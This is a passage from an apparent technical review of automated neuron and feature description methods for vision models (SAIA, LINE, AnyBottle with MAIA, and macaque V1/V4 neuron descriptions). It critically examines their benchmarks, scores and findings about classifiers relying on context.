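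The appendix also shows how extreme the strong setting is. A discount of up to 0.3 lowers the test models' accuracy by less than five points. Accuracy falls sharply above 0.5, and at the largest discount it is between 5 and 25 per cent, compared with at least 73 per cent without a discount. A model with α = 0.9 therefore fails to recognise most objects that lack the attribute, and few models in real use would depend that much on one cue.

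The benchmark covers 18 attributes:

| Group | Attributes | Models listed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 5 | 25 | bus, if red |
| Material | 2 | 6 | vase, if ceramic |
| Setting | 6 | 33 | bird, if on a beach |
| State | 1 | 7 | keyboard, if someone is typing |
| Demographic | 4 | 30 | apron, if a woman wears it |
| Counterfactual demographic | the same 4 | 30 | apron, if a man wears it |

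The lists add up to 131 models, one more than the stated total. The counterfactual models reverse the stereotypes of the demographic ones. Li and colleagues included them to test whether SAIA reports a model's actual behavior or the behavior people would expect.

### Scoring a description on 20 pictures

The main measure is the predictiveness score. For each description, a text-to-image model generates ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. The software uses a cut-off to label each of the test model's scores "high" or "low", and the predictiveness score is the share of the 20 pictures whose label matches the prediction.

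Suppose a bird model relies on beaches, with α = 0.9, and the detector gives every bird 0.8. An agent concludes that the model prefers birds near water. With a cut-off of 0.5, the invented results might be:

| Prediction | Pictures | Model's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 6 birds on beaches | 0.80 | yes |
| high | 4 birds by lakes and rivers | 0.08 | no |
| low | 9 birds in woods and fields | 0.08 | yes |
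| low | 1 bird on a sand dune, which SigLIP takes for a beach | 0.80 | no |

The predictiveness score is (6 + 9) / 20 = 0.75. The description "birds on beaches" would score close to 1. A wrong description such as "small birds" could produce 20 pictures of birds inland, all with low scores. The ten low predictions would then be correct, so even a useless description gets about 0.5.

SAIA's own check would instead compare the two groups' averages, which are 0.51 for the high group and 0.15 for the low group, a gap of 0.36. If that gap is below the threshold, the four lake birds and the bird on the dune give SAIA good reason to replace "water" with "beach".

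With α = 0.5, even a correct description can't score 1 on every model. A clearly visible bird in a forest might get 0.9 from the detector and 0.45 after the discount, while a half-hidden bird on a beach gets 0.42. Li and colleagues also tested the true descriptions to find the best achievable score.

### SAIA against agents that don't reflect

The researchers compared SAIA with three alternatives:

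- The MILAN-style method looks only at the exemplars that score highest and runs no experiments.
- The MAIA-style agent has SAIA's tools and backbone but keeps its first conclusion.
- The best-of-ten method runs ten MAIA-style agents separately and keeps the description with the highest predictiveness score.

SAIA's average predictiveness rose over the rounds, came close to that of the true descriptions, and ended above that of all three alternatives. This held for both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5, though at α = 0.5 the scores were lower throughout and the gains took more rounds.

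This result needs some caution, because SAIA's check and the predictiveness score are nearly the same test. In both, a language model turns the description into ten prompts of each kind, a generator draws them, and the description does well if the two groups of images score differently. Since SAIA keeps working until its description passes its own check, part of the rise in predictiveness over the rounds is built in.

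The best-of-ten method partly controls for this, since the researchers chose its winner using the predictiveness score itself. It had about as many attempts as SAIA's maximum and still did worse, so seeing its failures helps SAIA in a way that more attempts alone would not. For example, ten separate agents that see the same office photographs may all conclude "corporate settings".

The two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test avoids the problem because it compares the descriptions with the truth. This time GPT-4 was the judge, and it chose between SAIA's description and a rival's ten times for each comparison. With α = 0.9, it preferred SAIA's 59 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the rival, with margins of error of two or three points. SAIA's advantage was smaller with α = 0.5.

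These preferences are modest, though SAIA may have a larger advantage on some models. If both descriptions were correct for 80 per cent of the models, GPT-4 would choose between them at random, and if it always preferred SAIA's on the other 20 per cent, SAIA's overall preference rate would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A slight advantage on every model could produce the same figure.

GPT-4 preferred SAIA by about the same margin over each rival. If the MAIA-style agent had been much more accurate than the MILAN-style method, SAIA's lead over the MAIA-style agent should have been smaller. Running experiments without checking the conclusion seems to have added little to reading the exemplars, much as Haklay and colleagues later found for language models. One reason may be that these test models have unusually informative exemplars. With α = 0.9, if a bird model relies on beaches, nearly all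 of its highest-scoring photographs should show beaches.

### Unexpected people and faulty pictures

SAIA's descriptions of the counterfactual models were less predictive than those of the ordinary demographic models, though they also improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues suspect that Claude's prior beliefs lead it to favour familiar hypotheses. For example, an agent studying an apron classifier will probably think of women before men.

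They also checked whether SAIA keeps rewording one idea by using CLIP's text encoder to measure how similar its hypotheses for each model were to one another. The average similarity was 0.073, compared with 0.094 among the true descriptions of all the test models, which differ in both object and attribute. SAIA therefore considers varied hypotheses, but on a counterfactual model they may still not include the right one.

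The image generator adds its own bias. The researchers noticed that it nearly always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. If the tie classifier relies on the wearer being a woman, the pictures of men all score low, and SAIA finds no difference in the scores that would point to gender.

Li and colleagues tested this effect on a tie classifier that relies on men. In SAIA's prompts they replaced "a person" with "a man" in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of cases, and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the reliance on men at every setting. It needed more rounds when the generator was biased towards men, because pictures of men alone gave it nothing to compare them with.

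The test was easier than it may appear, because the replacement left "a woman wearing a tie" alone and SAIA could still write it. The test also covers only one classifier, whose reliance matched the stereotype. A tie classifier that relies on women would have been a harder case.

In another test, the researchers replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with empty text, so the generator drew something unrelated. SAIA noticed the problem in 80 per cent of these trials and either ignored the pictures or changed its approach. When the generator doesn't follow a prompt, SAIA often edits a real exemplar to get the picture it needs.

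Unrelated pictures are the easiest failure to notice, however. The errors that misled MAIA were subtler, such as a flag left on a pole that was supposed to be bare. SAIA's check can catch some of these errors when the scores don't fit the conclusion, but it relies on a generator that may make the same error.

### Models that rely on two attributes

Li and colleagues also built ten models with two attributes each. Five have a full response only when both are present, such as a bench classifier that needs wooden benches on beaches. The other five use the same pairs but accept either attribute. The table gives the number of models on which each agent found both, one or neither:

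| Agent | Model needs both: both / one / neither | Model accepts either: both / one / neither |
|---|---|---|
| MAIA-style | 0 / 4 / 1 | 0 / 2 / 3 |
| SAIA | 4 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 3 |

The paper reports these results as percentages, 80% against 0% for models that need both attributes and 20% against 0% for models that accept either. With five models in each group, only the first difference is much evidence that SAIA is better. If the two agents were equally good and succeeded four times in ten runs, all four successes would go to the same agent about once in 21 times. SAIA's single success on the models that accept either attribute could easily be luck.

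The bench classifier shows why the two groups are so different. Suppose α is 0.9 and the detector gives every bench 0.8:

| Bench | Model needs wood and beach | Model accepts wood or beach |
|---|---|---|
| wooden, on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| wooden, in a city | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| metal, on a beach | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| metal, in a city | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Suppose SAIA first concludes "wooden benches". If the model needs both wood and a beach, most pictures of wooden benches score low because they aren't on beaches. The conclusion fails the check, and SAIA continues until it finds the beach. If the model accepts either one, every wooden bench scores high and metal benches score low unless they happen to be on a beach. The conclusion then passes, and SAIA stops without finding the beach.

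Li and colleagues also blame stopping too soon, but that explains only the cases where an agent found one attribute. SAIA and the MAIA-style agent each found neither attribute on three of the five models. This may be because the agents change one attribute at a time. If an agent starts with a wooden bench on a beach and changes the wood to metal, the score doesn't drop. If it restores the wood and moves the bench to a city, the score doesn't drop either. The agent would see that the model relies on these attributes only by changing both at once. SAIA concluded that this model prefers traditional park benches with backrests, which are often wooden, in natural settings. The researchers suggest experiments that branch like a tree, so that the agent has to look for further attributes after it finds one.

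SAIA's check tests precision well and recall poorly, in the sense used in the crowd study of neuron labels. It shows whether pictures that fit the description score high, but it can easily miss pictures that score high and don't fit.

### What SAIA reported about CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on two existing models. The first was CLIP's Vision Transformer image encoder, which they turned into a classifier by measuring the cosine similarity between a picture and a text such as "A picture of a scientist". The second was YOLOv8, trained to detect objects for self-driving, and they used its detection score.

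SAIA reported that CLIP relies on "authority signals in conventional classroom settings rather than actual pedagogical engagement" for teachers, and on traditional laboratories for scientists. YOLOv8 favoured bikers seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle, and pedestrians at crosswalks. The poster describes these pedestrians more specifically, as people seen from the side while crossing a city street.

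To check these findings on photographs, the researchers chose real pictures with and without each attribute and measured the average scores, including those for CLIP's "wine glass":

| Concept | Model | Generated: with / without | Real: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass | CLIP | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
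| Biker | YOLOv8 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian | YOLOv8 | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All ten differences go in the direction that SAIA predicted, which Li and colleagues call strong support, but their sizes vary widely. On photographs, CLIP's gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses. The researchers give no margins of error for these averages, and a gap of 0.01 may be noise.

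The published sample pictures make the gaps look larger. The poster shows scores of 1.0, 0.88 and 0.74 for teachers with the attribute and 0.42, 0.20 and 0.02 for teachers without it. The raw averages are 0.22 and 0.17, so the poster's scores must be normalised.

Small differences can still matter in CLIP, which multiplies its similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities. If the similarity to "teacher" falls by 0.02 and the similarity to another label stays the same, the odds of "teacher" over that label fall by a factor of e², or about seven. But the other label's similarity will usually change too, and these averages don't show how often CLIP would choose the wrong label.

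The gaps for YOLOv8 are larger on photographs than on generated pictures. In photographs, pedestrians without the attribute score 86 per cent lower than those with it, similar to the gap for a test model with α = 0.9. For bikers, the generated pictures differ by only 9 per cent, much less than for any reliance in the benchmark. Perhaps FLUX.1-dev often ignored the viewing angle in the prompt. If so, the photographs are better evidence than the check SAIA uses to accept its conclusions.

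### Whether the attribute is the cause

Comparing photographs with and without a crosswalk is not a controlled experiment, because the scenes differ in other ways. A pedestrian on a crosswalk is often near the camera, in full view and in daylight, while one on a pavement may be small, in shadow or behind a parked car. A detector that has trouble with small or hidden people would show the same gap. Generated pictures can have the same problem, because prompts about a crosswalk and a country lane lead to different compositions. The most direct test would be to replace the crosswalk in one photograph with plain asphalt and measure the score again. SAIA has the editing tool for this, but its check on real photographs compares different scenes.

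Other studies show how hard it is to attribute such gaps to the background. CounterAnimal contains wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common settings and in uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. *SwordBench* (2026), a study of steering image models, reports that CLIP performs significantly worse on the uncommon photographs and takes this as a sign that CLIP partly uses the background. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) replaced the backgrounds with grey, cropped the pictures to the animal, and still found a gap for the CLIP models it examined. The animals in the uncommon photographs may themselves be harder to recognise.

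Independent work also supports the general idea that vision models rely on context. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) averaged CLIP's predictions over pictures with the same background and found that railway tracks strongly bias it towards "locomotive" and "bullet train", even when the labelled object is something else. For detectors, *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) treats the mixing of foreground and background as well known and studies it with driving data. Li and colleagues describe their findings about laboratories and biker poses as never observed before, which may be true of those particular cues, but CLIP and detectors were already known to rely on context.

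Some of the findings may not be faults. Nothing in a person's appearance makes them a teacher, so a model can reasonably match a picture of a teacher less closely to "teacher" when it doesn't show a classroom. But a pedestrian away from a crosswalk is still plainly a pedestrian, and a car that fails to detect one could kill them. Li and colleagues designed SAIA to find reliances, and they leave it to the model's users to judge which ones are harmful.

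The descriptions may also be incomplete. SAIA's check and its predictiveness score use only prompts written from the description under test, whereas MAIA's evaluation pooled prompts from several methods. If YOLOv8 also gave high scores to people with umbrellas, neither measure would be likely to include an image of one. The ten real exemplars might reveal it, but SAIA reviews them only if its conclusion fails the check.

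The results also don't show how often SAIA reports a reliance that doesn't exist, because every test model has one and SAIA is prompted to look for one. Setting α = 0 in the benchmark would produce models without an injected reliance, a useful control, but Li and colleagues report results only for 0.5 and 0.9. SAIA might still find something real in these models, since Grounding DINO may have biases of its own. The number of reliances SAIA reported in them, and the size of the gaps behind those reports, would give a baseline for judging a difference of 0.02 in CLIP.

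## Simpler search loops and new uses of MAIA, 2026

SAIA kept MAIA's freedom to design experiments and added a check at the end. *LINE*, by Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues in Warsaw (2026), removes most of that freedom. It uses a fixed loop in which a small language model only suggests short phrases and never sees a picture. Ordinary software does everything else, in the same order for every unit. The group released the method in April 2026 and has since revised it.

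### How LINE searches for a label

LINE keeps a scoreboard of the phrases it has tried on a unit and works as follows:

1. The software runs 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the subject model. It puts the names of the five classes with the highest average activation on the scoreboard, along with five random class names.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, reads the scoreboard and proposes one new phrase of one to three words.
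3. Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, draws five pictures of the phrase, with varying camera angles and lighting.
4. The software averages the unit's activation over the five pictures and adds the result to the scoreboard.

Steps 2 to 4 run ten times. The language model then receives the three best phrases and proposes one more that sums them up, which the software scores the same way. LINE returns the phrase with the highest score. The ten starting classes also get scores from generated pictures, so all the scores are comparable.

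Zaigrajew and colleagues show the whole search for unit 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places:

| Step | Phrase | Score |
|---|---|---|
| start | pool table | 0.88 |
| start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| start | barbell | 0.62 |
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
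| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The third proposal was a real improvement and wasn't on the starting list. The other nine achieved little. Three repeated phrases already on the scoreboard, and most of the rest were variations on gym equipment. Only "flat surface" followed up on the pool table, which had the best score at the start. The unit might respond to pool tables for a separate reason, and Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE tends to follow one strong lead and neglect a unit's other meanings.

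The summary step also went wrong, because its prompt calls for what the high-scoring phrases share and the low-scoring ones lack, but the language model receives only the top three phrases. Here these were "weightlifting", "pool table" and "dumbbell". The model treated "dumbbell" as the low scorer, although its score of 0.72 was close to the 0.88 for "pool table", and concluded that the unit responds to exercise involving a table.

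MAIA could have used one program to draw a pool table in an empty room, a weightlifter on a beach and an empty gym. LINE can't design such a comparison because it can only name something and have it drawn. It has no exemplars, no masks showing where the unit responds, and no way to change one thing in a picture. The prompt also requires each new phrase to relate to the highest-scoring ones, so the model mostly uses a low score as a sign of what to avoid.

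The loop still tests more than a one-pass method. ImageNet has a class for bow ties, so the invented bow-tie unit would probably start with "bow tie" on its scoreboard. Pictures of bow ties without dogs would then activate the unit strongly, which the 15 exemplars couldn't show.

The fixed structure also avoids the problems that open models had as MAIA's backbone, because the model writes no code and handles no images, and the software records the scores. A person can read the complete search afterwards, including the pictures and the model's reason for each phrase. This makes some failures easy to see, such as the image generator failing to draw "weighted axis" because the phrase is too abstract.

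### CoSy measures almost the same thing

For their main evaluation, Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy, a benchmark from 2024 that also tests labels on generated pictures. A text-to-image model draws pictures of the label, and the software compares the unit's activations on them, *A*, with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs, *C*. CoSy has two scores. AUC, which INVERT also uses, is here the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control photograph. The mean activation difference, or MAD, is

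MAD = (mean of A − mean of C) / standard deviation of C,

which has no upper limit.

The control photographs are the same for every label of a given unit, so the mean and standard deviation of *C* are constant. The label with the highest MAD is therefore the one whose generated pictures have the highest mean activation, which is what LINE searches for. In the main tests, LINE and CoSy used the same image generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues write in an appendix that they designed LINE's score to align with CoSy.

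This gives LINE an advantage over methods that weren't searching for the same thing. Both the search and the test can also favour labels that are too narrow, as MAIA's predictive evaluation could. If generated pictures behave like the photographs that fit the same label, the scores for the invented dog unit, which responds most strongly to golden retrievers in snow, are:

| Label | LINE's score | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
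|---|---|---|---|---|
| golden retriever in snow | 10.0 | 0.98 | 4.0 | 0.57 |
| dog | 7.6 | 0.92 | 3.0 | 0.99 |

Only the correlation, the score from the 2025 crowd study, ranks the accurate label higher. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that neither AUC nor MAD passes all the sanity checks that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng proposed for such scores in 2025.

When LINE's generator was replaced with FLUX.1-dev, the one SAIA uses, and CoSy kept Stable Diffusion XL, LINE's overall AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and its MAD from 3.71 to 3.41. Both scores were still well above the best one-pass results of 0.84 and 2.74, so sharing a generator with CoSy explains little of LINE's lead. LINE still searches for the highest mean activation, so the swap doesn't remove the target it shares with CoSy.

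Their other response was to measure correlation as well, using SigLIP's similarity between the label and each photograph in a whole validation set.

### LINE against the one-pass methods

The table gives the average AUC and then the average correlation for 100 units in a late layer of each network. DINOv3 is a later version of DINO.

| Subject model | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
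|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.057 | 0.90 / 0.041 | 0.85 / 0.047 | 0.77 / 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 / 0.051 | 0.89 / 0.029 | 0.80 / 0.020 | 0.85 / 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.081 | 0.87 / 0.033 | 0.88 / 0.048 | 0.85 / 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 / 0.036 | 0.89 / 0.024 | 0.84 / 0.016 | 0.84 / 0.057 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.94 / 0.026 | 0.74 / 0.007 | 0.79 / 0.023 | 0.64 / 0.008 |
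| DINOv3 | 0.94 / 0.032 | 0.76 / 0.009 | 0.76 / 0.024 | 0.62 / 0.011 |
| All | 0.95 / 0.047 | 0.84 / 0.024 | 0.82 / 0.024 | 0.76 / 0.041 |

LINE has the highest AUC on every network, but the correlations are all below 0.1. Describe-and-Dissect has the highest correlation on both networks trained on Places365. LINE's search starts from ImageNet's object names, which probably suit a network trained on places less well.

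LINE's first place overall also depends on a bug that Zaigrajew and colleagues found in how Describe-and-Dissect crops images for Vision Transformers. The bug affects the ViT and DINOv3 rows. The researchers don't expect a fix to close the gap with LINE, given how Describe-and-Dissect did on convolutional networks. That is a fair inference for AUC but not for correlation, where Describe-and-Dissect averages 0.058 on the four ResNets and LINE 0.056.

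The low correlations don't match earlier results either. In the automated test by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect both scored above 0.15 on late units of an ImageNet ResNet-50, with CLIP-Dissect ahead. Here CLIP-Dissect reaches 0.033 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.066. Both tests rely on SigLIP, but Zaigrajew and colleagues correlate with a raw similarity, which varies somewhat even between photographs unrelated to the label. That may explain the difference. Because the ranking reverses between two versions of the same test, it is weak support for any of the methods.

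### What the ten rounds add

One of the variants shows how much the loop itself contributes. It skips the language model and returns the best class name from the starting scoreboard:

| Overall average | Best starting name | Full LINE |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| MAD | 3.01 | 3.71 |
| Correlation | 0.045 | 0.047 |

The loop raises the two scores that match its target but barely changes the correlation. On three of the six networks, the correlation was higher without the loop. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to the choice of score and suggest that future versions could aim at correlation-like measures. MAIA's prompt is also biased towards the strongest responses.

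The winning label was one of the starting class names for about three quarters of the units, and the language model wrote it for the rest. In runs of 20 rounds instead of ten, scores rose quickly for five or six rounds, more slowly until about the fifteenth, and barely after that.

The starting list matters a great deal. With only a tenth of the class names available, the MAD for the ImageNet ResNet-50 fell by a third, from 5.63 to 3.74, and the language model's proposals didn't make up the loss. AUC fell by at most 0.06, which the researchers take as a sign of robustness, but AUC changes little once it is near 1.

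Joining the three best phrases from the scoreboard with "AND" raised correlation from 0.047 to 0.072, a larger gain on that metric than the search gave. Longer labels had also helped Linear Explanations. Zaigrajew and colleagues still return a single phrase by default, because the joined labels can be hard to read or consist of synonyms.

The LINE paper also reports tests of some finished labels on photographs. An image-editing model removed the labelled object from pictures that strongly activated the unit. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the activations of two units close to zero. In other cases, the editor left the object in place or altered something else. It also sometimes changed the size of the picture, which can lower the activation whether or not the label is right. This test comes after LINE has chosen its label, so a bad result doesn't start a new search, as it would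 in SAIA.

### No scores for MAIA

Zaigrajew and colleagues present LINE as a simpler alternative to agents, but they compare it only with one-pass methods. In their review of earlier work, they describe MAIA and OpenMAIA, a version built on open models, as complex "multi-billion-parameter workflows", but give no scores for them. LINE's own language model has eight billion parameters. They also call LINE the first iterative method of its kind that requires no training and needs access only to a unit's activations, although MAIA fits that description too.

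We therefore can't tell whether LINE's labels are better or worse than an agent's. We could test this by running both on the same units and comparing correlations rather than CoSy scores, which would favour LINE.

LINE isn't clearly faster than MAIA either. It took 6 to 9 minutes per unit on data-centre graphics cards, depending on the network, and spent 88 per cent of the measured time generating images. Oikarinen and colleagues had estimated 7.5 minutes per unit for MAIA, on different hardware. LINE has a clearer advantage in cost, because all its parts are free to download and a run incurs no fees to a model provider.

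### Labelling features already known to be spurious

LINE's pictures can also serve as explanations, because the winning phrase comes with five images that activate the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared these images with the output of DiffExplainer and its successor DEXTER, which both adjust the prompt of a text-to-image model until its pictures activate a unit as strongly as possible. To do this, they use gradients, which indicate whether to raise or lower each number in the prompt's internal representation. Using gradients requires access to the subject model's internals and a lot of memory, and in practice often limits such systems to older image generators. DEXTER also uses a text model to keep the prompt in ordinary words.

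The test used Salient ImageNet, a dataset that lists the five most important internal features for a class and marks each as part of the object or spurious. The model tested was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. The researchers chose three classes whose features mostly belong to the object (jeep, daisy and rifle) and three with heavily spurious features (patio, bathing cap and seat belt).

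LINE's pictures activated the features more strongly than DEXTER's on average, but often less strongly than DiffExplainer's. Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that DiffExplainer reaches its high activations partly through visual noise that explains nothing. That is plausible, and also a reason to be careful with LINE's rule of choosing the phrase with the highest activation.

The labels are more revealing than the activations:

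| Class | Feature | DEXTER's label | LINE's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing cap | 1340 | shoulder | swimsuit |
| Bathing cap | 755 | population | graduation attire |
| Seat belt | 50 | park | car mirror |
| Patio | 194 | window | iPod |
| Jeep | 1100 | truck | European fire salamander |
| Daisy | 120 | daisy | ground beetle |
| Daisy | 1105 | flower | sulphur-crested cockatoo |

Some of LINE's labels would help an auditor by suggesting that a classifier relies on an object's surroundings, such as swimsuits for a bathing cap or car mirrors for a seat belt. Others look like the nearest match from a list of ImageNet classes. For the daisy features, LINE's labels were a cockatoo, a ground beetle, a tick spider, "spiny" and one daisy, while DEXTER's were "daisy" four times and "flower" once. Zaigrajew and colleagues nevertheless see strong agreement between the two methods on the three object-based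 classes.

LINE could be right about some of these. A sulphur-crested cockatoo is white with a yellow crest, so feature 1105 might respond to white next to yellow, as in a daisy. An agent could help to settle this by requesting a picture of something else in those colours, but LINE would test one only if it happened to come up with the right phrase.

The comparison has no known answers to check against, so it can't show which method labels the features more accurately. It also starts from features that Salient ImageNet had already tied to a class and marked as spurious, so it doesn't test SAIA's kind of task, such as discovering that a seat-belt classifier relies on car interiors.

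### MAIA as the last step of a larger system

*AnyBottle* (October 2026) keeps MAIA but gives it fewer things to describe, to reduce the cost of running the agent. Its classifier is a concept bottleneck model, which computes the class only from an image's scores on a list of concepts.

The candidates come from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features, trained on the patch outputs of a version of CLIP. At seven and a half minutes each, MAIA would need about 1,000 hours to describe them all. The researchers therefore choose the features first, without names. They train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the same CLIP outputs, and then build up a small classifier one feature at a time:

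1. The software finds the images on which the small classifier differs most from the teacher.
2. In those images, it finds the patches that the teacher relies on and the small classifier ignores. Features that are active there become candidates.
3. For each candidate *j*, it computes

   s(j) = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖,

   where *cⱼ* lists the feature's activation on every image and *R* is the part of the teacher's output that the chosen features don't yet explain. The feature with the highest score joins the list.

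The process stops when the small classifier is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving. The researchers ran it on six image datasets, of which ISIC-7 contains photographs of skin lesions:

| Dataset | Classes | Features kept | Accuracy compared with the teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Mixed-20 | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
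| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

For Imagenette, MAIA's work falls from 1,000 hours to about four. MAIA then describes each feature by running experiments. The researchers prefer this to the usual practice of matching a feature to words with CLIP, because generating and editing images can show whether a feature responds to colour or shape.

Some of the resulting names are precise, such as "erect pointed animal ear at top of head" for a feature in the dog classifier. At least one is wrong. MAIA named an Imagenette feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the feature's top images seem to show the handle of a chainsaw. The feature responds consistently to something like a gripped mechanical handle, so the name is too narrow. MAIA's labels were also too narrow in the crowd study.

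The reported results cover accuracy, the number of features and how similar each feature's top images are. None of these depends on the names MAIA gives the features, so the results don't show how common such errors are. The researchers list human or automated checks of the names as future work. They also recommend that a person review the names, which is realistic for 34 features but much less so for the 447 in the skin-lesion classifier, where a mistake could matter most.

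Reviewing the feature names can also expose problems in the classifier. One of the skin-lesion features is "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", and a doctor who saw it would have reason to ask why hair affects the diagnosis. The selection process rewards agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on hair, the small classifier will too.

### How interpretable are the features?

Oikarinen and colleagues had suggested that MAIA might do better on sparse autoencoder features, which tend to have one meaning each. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) gives reason to doubt that the usual measures can show whether features have one meaning. It compared measures of a good sparse autoencoder for images, such as how well it rebuilds the original activations, how few features are active at once, how little the features' directions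 overlap, and how similar the images that activate a feature are. These measures did not agree with one another or with a more direct test of whether a feature can be described in words.

They adapted that test, the autointerpretability score, from work on language models. Captions describe each part of an image. For each feature, a language model reads the captions and activations for five of the ten most activating images and explains what the feature responds to. A language model then uses this explanation to predict the activations on the other five and on five random images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method with a user study.

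The finding matters for AnyBottle, whose researchers judge its features partly by scoring how consistent each feature's top images are. The study doesn't include that score but does include a similar one, so consistent top images may not mean that a feature is easy to name.

The autointerpretability score can also be high for an explanation that is too narrow. For the invented dog unit, all ten top images would be golden retrievers in snow, and about two times in three the five random photographs would include no other dogs. In those cases, the explanation "golden retriever in snow" would predict every image correctly. Sampling some images from the middle of the activation range would catch the error more often.

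### Describing neurons in a monkey's brain

Describing a neuron and then drawing pictures from the description also works on models of real brains. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (2026), Lad, Franke and colleagues, including Rott Shaham, studied 438 neurons from V1, the first visual area of the cortex in macaque monkeys, and 205 from V4, a later area. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through a digital twin, a network trained to predict how the recorded neurons respond to pictures. For each neuron, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro summarised captions of the 15 most and 15 least activating images in a short description, and Google's Imagen 4.0 drew new pictures from it. For 96.1 per cent of the V4 neurons, pictures of the preferred features drove the predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images, while random images did so for about 10 per cent. The method makes only one pass,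 since Gemini doesn't revise its description after seeing the results. The twin supplied all the responses, so the test is evidence about the real neurons only as far as the twin is accurate. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6 per cent of the V4 neurons but only 56 per cent of those in V1, perhaps because the fine patterns that suppress a V1 neuron are hard to put into words.
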